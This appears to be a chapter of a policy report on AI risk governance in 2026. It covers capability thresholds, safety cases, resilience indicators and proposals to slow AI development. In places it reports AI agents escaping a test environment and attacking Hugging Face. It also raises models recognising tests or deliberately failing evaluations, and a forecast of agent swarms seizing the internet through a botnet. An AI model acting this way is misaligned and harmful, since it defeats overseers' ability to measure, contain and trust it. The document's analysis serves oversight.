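AI developers have tried to give emergency plans a trigger by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Agreeing in advance what to do at each level should shorten the decision delay. Thresholds worked best when models clearly failed the tests for these abilities. By 2026 the best models were passing many of the tests, and companies had to rely more on judgement and forecasts.

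### One biological threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers chemical and biological weapons, is based on a threat model in which someone with a science degree but no specialist training wants to make a known weapon. In this scenario, an AI model explains the method, spots mistakes and helps with each stage until the person can use the weapon.

According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside guide to Anthropic's assessments, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds of weapon. Because "significantly" is not a numerical standard, people at the company have to judge whether a model has reached CB-1.

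Anthropic tests only parts of the path to a weapon, using virology questions and trials in which people write laboratory procedures, because testing the whole path would mean asking volunteers to build one. These tests are better for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses won't help a novice much, but one that answers them all may still fail to get a novice through the laboratory work, as the Active Site trial suggested.

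Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it gave specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time. The company's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, though approved users can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays people who find ways round the blocks, watches for new threats and protects the model's parameters from theft. With these safeguards, it considered the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

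Anthropic sets out this reasoning in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, according to AINews. For each threat model, it describes the relevant AI models, what they can do, the safeguards and the overall risk.

Anthropic's August 2026 report showed that a company can set a threshold, run its tests and decide to act, but still fail to apply a safeguard to all users. Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 it hadn't noticed that its biological classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk, but to no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

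### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic first applied these stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called the decision precautionary. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule that out from its tests.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can do tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as having "High" biological capability while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence of this. By December, OpenAI was also planning as though each new model might pose a high hacking risk.

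Waiting for proof would have taken too long, since the Active Site trial's results weren't published until nine months after the release of Opus 4. They suggested only a modest benefit to novices, so the companies may have acted earlier than they needed to. As a result, the classifiers could block some legitimate biologists, but that harm seems small compared with the danger of acting late.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the next threshold, "Critical", needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, based on its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out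 how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research would make it harder to prepare for every other danger, because defenders would have less warning of each new capability and a backlog would form sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out two ways to meet this threshold, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. The first is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is making two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

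Anthropic has struggled to measure this. In February 2026 it rated the risk from automated research as very low. Its models scored too close to the maximum on its tests for the results to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It criticised the survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

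In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

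So "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because the threshold is two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

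METR released that review on 5 November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including unreleased models' scores. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa give the figures behind this estimate.

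| What METR measured or judged | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

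METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

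The staff's estimate of 12 can be reconciled with an overall figure of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better research ideas. If computing normally supplies between a third and a half of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, ideas have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about six to nine times. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to around ten because ideas get harder to find over time.

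That shows only that the staff's estimate is possible. The estimate came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up too. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, since publishing methods for faster research could shorten the adaptation buffer. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

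On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's future research, while the earlier statement concerns only that model.

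Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had missed such an acceleration. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test more thoroughly whether models do what their developers intend. It doesn't oblige the company to stop. As of 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

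### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has temporarily halted training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, which it believes put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). On 28 September 2026, it published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. A safety case requires developers to explain why it is safe to continue, instead of letting them continue until a test suggests danger, as a capability threshold does.

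OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

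Requiring a safety case before training continues could catch dangers that a release review would miss. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But a safety case can rest on false assumptions. One written in June 2026 might have relied on the isolation of OpenAI's test environment, which the agents got past in July.

### Why risk assessments go out of date

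A risk report describes a company's models at one time, and several things can make it unreliable soon afterwards.

Most obviously, tests become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. Anthropic also shared a little extra evidence with METR. This is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but others can't repeat it as they could a test. Harder tests would help, but one that takes a year to write may be too easy by the time it is finished.

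Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it was concerned that the model might recognise tests, which could weaken the evidence about its intentions, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. A model could also deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, so a low score would not prove that it lacks them.

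A model's abilities can grow after its release without any change to its parameters, for example if someone connects it to better search tools or laboratory robots, or runs many copies together. OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries before attacking Hugging Face, so testing a single agent would have underestimated the danger.

Thresholds also tend to cover one dangerous ability at a time, while an attack usually requires several. A model that gets somewhat better at finding security flaws, writing deceptive emails and moving through networks might make a complete attack much more likely to succeed without crossing the threshold for any one of these abilities.

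### Estimating every step of an attack

Quantitative risk models try to include these combined effects. The nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, break each attack into steps. Experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step when using an AI model with a given score on a hacking benchmark. A computer then simulates the attack many times, drawing different values from the experts' ranges, to show how uncertain the overall estimate is.

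Here is a simplified ransomware attack with invented figures. Each percentage is the chance of success if the previous steps have worked.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 40% | 60% |
| Gain administrator control | 30% | 45% |
| Destroy the backups | 20% | 30% |
| Lock the files before anyone reacts | 50% | 75% |
| Complete the whole attack | 1.2% | 6.1% |

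AI makes each step 1.5 times as likely to succeed and the whole attack about five times as likely to succeed, so a company that waits for the success rate at any single step to double would not react.

In the model, defenders could also reduce the risk without any action by the AI developer. If the victim kept a copy of its data offline, and the attacker's chance of destroying the backups fell to 5%, the attack would succeed about 1% of the time even with AI, slightly less than the original figure.

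But errors multiply as well. If AI raised the chance of success at each step by a factor of 1.2, the whole attack would succeed 2.5% of the time. If the factor were 1.8, it would succeed 12.6% of the time, and experts could easily disagree that much about the factor. Like any threat model, this one also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Its main advantage over a single threshold is that analysts can update the steps a new AI model affects and see how much the overall chance of success changes.

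OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also involves estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The company's work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

### Legal duties to update

The law now requires some of this work. OpenAI says it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

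Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. These requirements address the problem of a model becoming more dangerous after release, but only if the company notices the change.

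SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish an explanation of any material change within 30 days. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a model can speed up research or escape control without being released to the public. TensorFeed reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

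Open-weight models have been three to eight months behind the frontier, so with reviews six months apart, a capability that appears just after one review could be widely available before the next. The duty to revise a report when something changes is therefore more useful than the regular deadline. The rules also let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can comply by honestly reporting a risk that others would consider too high.

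### Should companies be able to move their thresholds?

Companies argue that thresholds must be flexible because nobody knew in 2023 what the dangerous abilities of 2026 would be. A badly drawn threshold can force a company to spend effort on a harmless model while a dangerous one passes. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

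They also point to competition. Anthropic's policy recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A company's caution may not make anyone safer if its customers just move to a less careful competitor.

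Critics reply that a company can use the same reasons to excuse almost any change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite thresholds when models cross them in ways that seem harmless. Competing companies could also lower their standards in small steps, each because another has done so. The company that sets a threshold also usually decides whether a model has reached it. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the leadership can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees the decision.

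Outside review helps, but the companies have largely set its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't veto the review or redact anything, and METR expected different terms in future. Mowshowitz, at first sceptical of the risk reports, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

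When a company changes a capability threshold, it may be correcting a mistake or lowering its standard, and the timing helps show which. A company that revises a threshold before testing a model, and explains which part of the threat model was wrong, is probably correcting a mistake. If it revises the threshold after a model has crossed it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the standard has slipped. Outsiders can check this only if companies publish the old and new wording and the dates of their tests. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy, which show how the wording changed.

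OpenAI has since proposed that developers share thresholds, so that no company has to hold back alone. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. The thresholds would start with how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't set the first one. Shared thresholds would weaken the excuse that a rival has lower standards, but companies could still agree on ones that are too loose. Judging whether they are too loose also requires knowing how well hospitals, utilities and governments could cope if the safeguards failed, which tests of an AI model can't measure.

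## Measuring a country's resilience: the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

An AI model that helps criminals attack hospitals is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals keep no offline backups than in one whose hospitals can restore their records within a day. Developers' risk assessments focus on the model and mostly ignore such differences. Researchers call this the context gap. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2025, is an early attempt to close it by measuring how ready a country is.

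### What the framework measures

Nobody can measure resilience directly, so researchers measure stand-ins for it, called indicators. Gandhi and colleagues divide their indicators into those for vulnerability, those for the capacity to cope right after an attack, and those for the capacity to adapt over years.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Dependence on online services; share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of terrorist groups |
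| Coping capacity | How widely organisations install patches; number of security specialists | Stocks of medicines; training for doctors and emergency crews |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards for critical infrastructure; training of future specialists | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning for health emergencies |

Other indicators, such as national income and the quality of the civil service, apply to both kinds of attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control as a third risk but decided that researchers hadn't yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

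"The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework" suggests that developers could use its results to adjust a model's safeguards to each country, for example by making the model refuse more hacking requests where defences are weak. That would do little against cyberattacks, because an attacker in a well-defended country can use the model against a hospital in a poorly defended one. The framework seems more useful to governments deciding which of their weaknesses to fix.

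### The trial in Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using only public data. They chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected the data to be easy to find, but some figures were old, and they had to use rough substitutes for others. For example, they used the country's 1.8 million accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in place of the number of security specialists. For another entry, Claude, apparently the AI model, gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents a B−.

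| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | 4.6 on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Businesses with ten or more staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | 19.5% on average in the OECD |
| Real-time disease surveillance | 100% | First in the world |
| Oversight of biological research that could be misused | 50% | Second in the world |
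| Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% | None given |
| Hospitals in a small Queensland survey that had trained for chemical or biological attacks in the past year | 2 of 6 | None given |

Australia was strong at detecting disease and had a national centre that responds to cyberattacks around the clock. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its training for chemical and biological attacks, its government cybersecurity and its supply of security staff. It also did not require screening of DNA orders.

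The assessment gives no overall score because it does not define how much resilience is enough and covers no other country for comparison. Many of its sources are international rankings, but a high rank can hide a serious weakness. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of risky biology, even though it scored only 50% and had no DNA screening.

The indicators also don't measure Australia's dependence on a few foreign technology companies, although Gandhi and colleagues describe two events in which this dependence harmed the country. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Australia more than A$1 billion. In 2021, Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days in a dispute over payments to publishers, disrupting public health messages during the pandemic.

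### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

An overall score would also require someone to decide how much each category counts. Suppose two countries have the following scores out of 100, where a higher score for vulnerability means the country is less vulnerable.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 80 | 50 |
| Coping capacity | 70 | 50 |
| Adaptive capacity | 30 | 70 |
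| Average with equal weights | 60 | 56.7 |
| Average if adaptive capacity counts for half | 52.5 | 60 |

Country A ranks first when the weights are equal, but not when adaptive capacity counts for half. Someone who expects an attack next month might reasonably choose equal weights, while someone planning for the next decade might give adaptive capacity half the weight.

How the scores are combined also matters. An average lets a good score in one category make up for a bad score in another, but attackers look for the weak spot. Multiplying the three scores instead puts Country B slightly ahead, even with equal weights.

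The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, takes the strictest approach when it assesses government bodies. It checks eight basic protections, such as installing patches, limiting administrators' powers and keeping backups, and rates each body by its weakest protection. In 2025, at least 46% of government bodies reached the required level on any given one of seven protections, but only 22% reached it on all eight, according to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

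### A score can fall when security hasn't

A single year's figure, such as that 22%, can also mislead because the standard behind it can change. The share was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. It fell in 2024 mainly because ASD had tightened its standard in November 2023 to keep up with attackers, not because Australian security had collapsed. For instance, ASD began to require forms of login that resist phishing, so bodies that still relied on security questions no longer passed.

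If ASD had left the standard unchanged, scores would have been easier to compare across years, but the same score would have indicated less protection each year. As AI improves attackers' methods, a country has to do more to stay equally safe. An agency can separate the effect of a new standard from changes in defences by scoring everyone under both the old and new standards for a year.

### Do preparedness scores predict anything?

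No AI-enabled catastrophe has yet tested the framework, but the COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar measure. The Global Health Security Index, which NTI helps produce, rates 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both countries went on to have very high death tolls in the pandemic.

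Early comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes did not support the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million in the first half of 2020. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have produced a negative one. A World Health Organization assessment performed no better. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests found that the index had failed.

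NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied in April 2020 that no country had been fully prepared and that "capacity alone is insufficient". It noted that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. These weaknesses may help to explain the American death toll, but they are a poor defence of the overall score, since a country could have them and still come first. The GHS Index team later conceded that it hadn't anticipated such an inadequate response from high-scoring countries. According to the GHS Index website, a revised version in 2021 lowered the American score and lowered the British one by more.

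A better defence is that the early comparisons were unfair. Countries with good laboratories count more of their COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, or deaths above the normal number, which don't depend on doctors diagnosing the virus. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between excess deaths and the index was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account.

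*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* describes a similar reversal after corrections for undercounting and age. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, the correlation between scores and death rates also changed over time, from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

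This defence has limits. Some of Ledesma's co-authors worked at NTI, and the result disappeared when the team instead used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Ledesma and colleagues note that those estimates rely more on reported deaths. The parts of the index that best predicted survival were also not specific to pandemics. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, but only −0.12 for practising emergency plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations.

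*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries. Those with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker when rich countries and emerging economies were analysed separately. A real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, but the most likely explanation is that the index mostly distinguishes countries with strong institutions from countries with weak ones. It is much less useful for ranking similar countries or for helping a government identify which plan will save lives.

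This matters for the Australian trial because Gandhi and colleagues took much of their biological data from the index. Their cyber data may also suffer from undercounting. Only 35% of Australian government bodies told ASD that they had reported at least half of the incidents they saw. A country that detects and reports more attacks can therefore look more vulnerable than one that misses them.

### Keeping the picture current

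Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework describes a country at one moment and suggest adding data over time. Yearly updates would be too slow for some indicators, because new AI capabilities can spread within months, but a government doesn't need to remeasure everything at the same pace. The number of hospital beds changes slowly, whereas the time organisations take to install patches can become critical as soon as a new model speeds up attacks. ASD already combines a yearly survey with quarterly automated scans of government websites and email systems.

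Governments could also recheck the relevant indicators whenever testers find an important new capability. It would help to record how long defences take, so that governments can compare this with how long attackers need. Suppose most companies install urgent patches within 30 days. That is adequate if attackers need 60 days to turn a patch into an attack, but far too slow if AI lets them do it in two days.

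Developers know most about new capabilities, and governments know most about hospitals and power grids, so each needs information from the other. But they can't publish all of it. ASD, for example, reports only totals because naming the weakest government bodies would show attackers which ones to target.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., August 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents to others, including companies that don't train the underlying models, to examine how a company's choices affect society's resilience. A company adds to vulnerability by giving widely used agents more freedom to act without approval. It adds to coping capacity if customers can stop an agent quickly and see what it did, and to adaptive capacity if it invites outside testing and reports its failures publicly.

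Simons and colleagues applied their 16 indicators to Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. Microsoft had done most where safety also helps to sell products, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity and selling security tools. They found less on commitments that could cost it money, such as compensating people whom agents harm or setting firm limits in advance. For example, Microsoft's policy for models at its highest risk level was further review rather than a ban on release.

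The method can show only what a company discloses, so a company may have safeguards that the method misses, and the published ones may not work. The results also depend on how researchers read the documents. Simons and colleagues write that Microsoft's documents don't discuss rapid intervention, yet the evidence they list includes automatic containment of security incidents and checks that stop risky actions by agents. They propose having several people classify the same passages independently, then testing whether companies with better scores have fewer or milder incidents. The second test could repeat the early mistake with COVID-19, because companies that report their incidents honestly would seem to have more of them.

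### Evidence and money

Indicators are only useful if the measures they track reduce harm. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. But research on natural disasters and public health suggests that preparation helps societies withstand and recover from technological failures. The report recommends trying measures on a small scale and revising them based on the results.

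They also warn that one weak service can slow the recovery of others. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Separate scores for airports and railways would not have revealed that problem.

Spending is small, and much of it has little to do with catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues list the first four commitments below. The last comes from a statement by Taylor, the OpenAI Foundation's chair, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

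| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Research grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Labelling AI-generated media and educating the public |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
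| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion within a year | Medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes |

The first four come to less than $70 million, about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported the Foundation's much larger pledge on 24 March, but Taylor doesn't say how much of it will go to resilience. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together, again without saying how it will divide the money. Its resilience programme will start with children's safety, biosecurity and safer AI models. Of these, biosecurity would do most to help society withstand a catastrophe.

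These figures leave out ordinary spending on hospitals, emergency services and computer security, which probably does far more for resilience than anything labelled as AI funding. In Australia, for example, 91% of government bodies had plans to improve their cybersecurity in 2025, and 83% of those bodies had funded their plans, according to ASD.

Bengio and colleagues explain that organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because much of the benefit goes to others, as with DNA screening. Governments can encourage more investment by offering tax credits, promising to buy defences that companies have yet to develop, or making companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

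## Proposals to slow AI progress so that defences can catch up

If a society can't build its defences fast enough, it could try to delay the AI capabilities they are meant to protect against. Calls to slow or stop AI development go back to at least 2023. In October 2025 a group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and religious leaders called for a ban on "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI more intelligent than all of humanity, until it was reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, 2025). In 2026 many of the people who build the most capable models called for milder measures.

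On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter's central request, that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

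Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply, and the Hugging Face intrusion could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

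1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the alignment of models and of the training process.
2. Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competitors can't always coordinate legally.
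3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try, as far as possible, to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the essay and promised evaluators access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

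### The forecast of an internet takeover

The essay's most specific warning was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), which Amodei thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this worry on how fast AI was advancing and gave no probability. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the period runs from March to September 2027.

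Experts and executives responded mostly to his remedy. Altman and Musk backed a slowdown but did not defend the dates. The blogger Rod Trent attacked the essay as self-serving in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), but accepted that swarms able to write exploits, persist and hide are "a real security problem".

A very large botnet is plausible because so many devices run old software. In 2016 the Mirai botnet hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Taking over the entire internet would also require breaching its best-defended companies, and there is much less evidence that agents could soon do that. Most of the actions OpenAI's agents tried at Hugging Face failed. But a botnet of poorly defended machines could still do great damage.

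### The White House accord and the five principles

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from breaking into other systems
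- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

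Amodei went further on 30 November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quote the details.

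1. Risk assessment requirements: a company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
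3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to give them roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models.
5. Pacing the frontier: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

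Much of Amodei's proposal is inspection, but the waiting period, the industry-wide limit and the power to block a model would slow development directly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

### How much time the measures would buy

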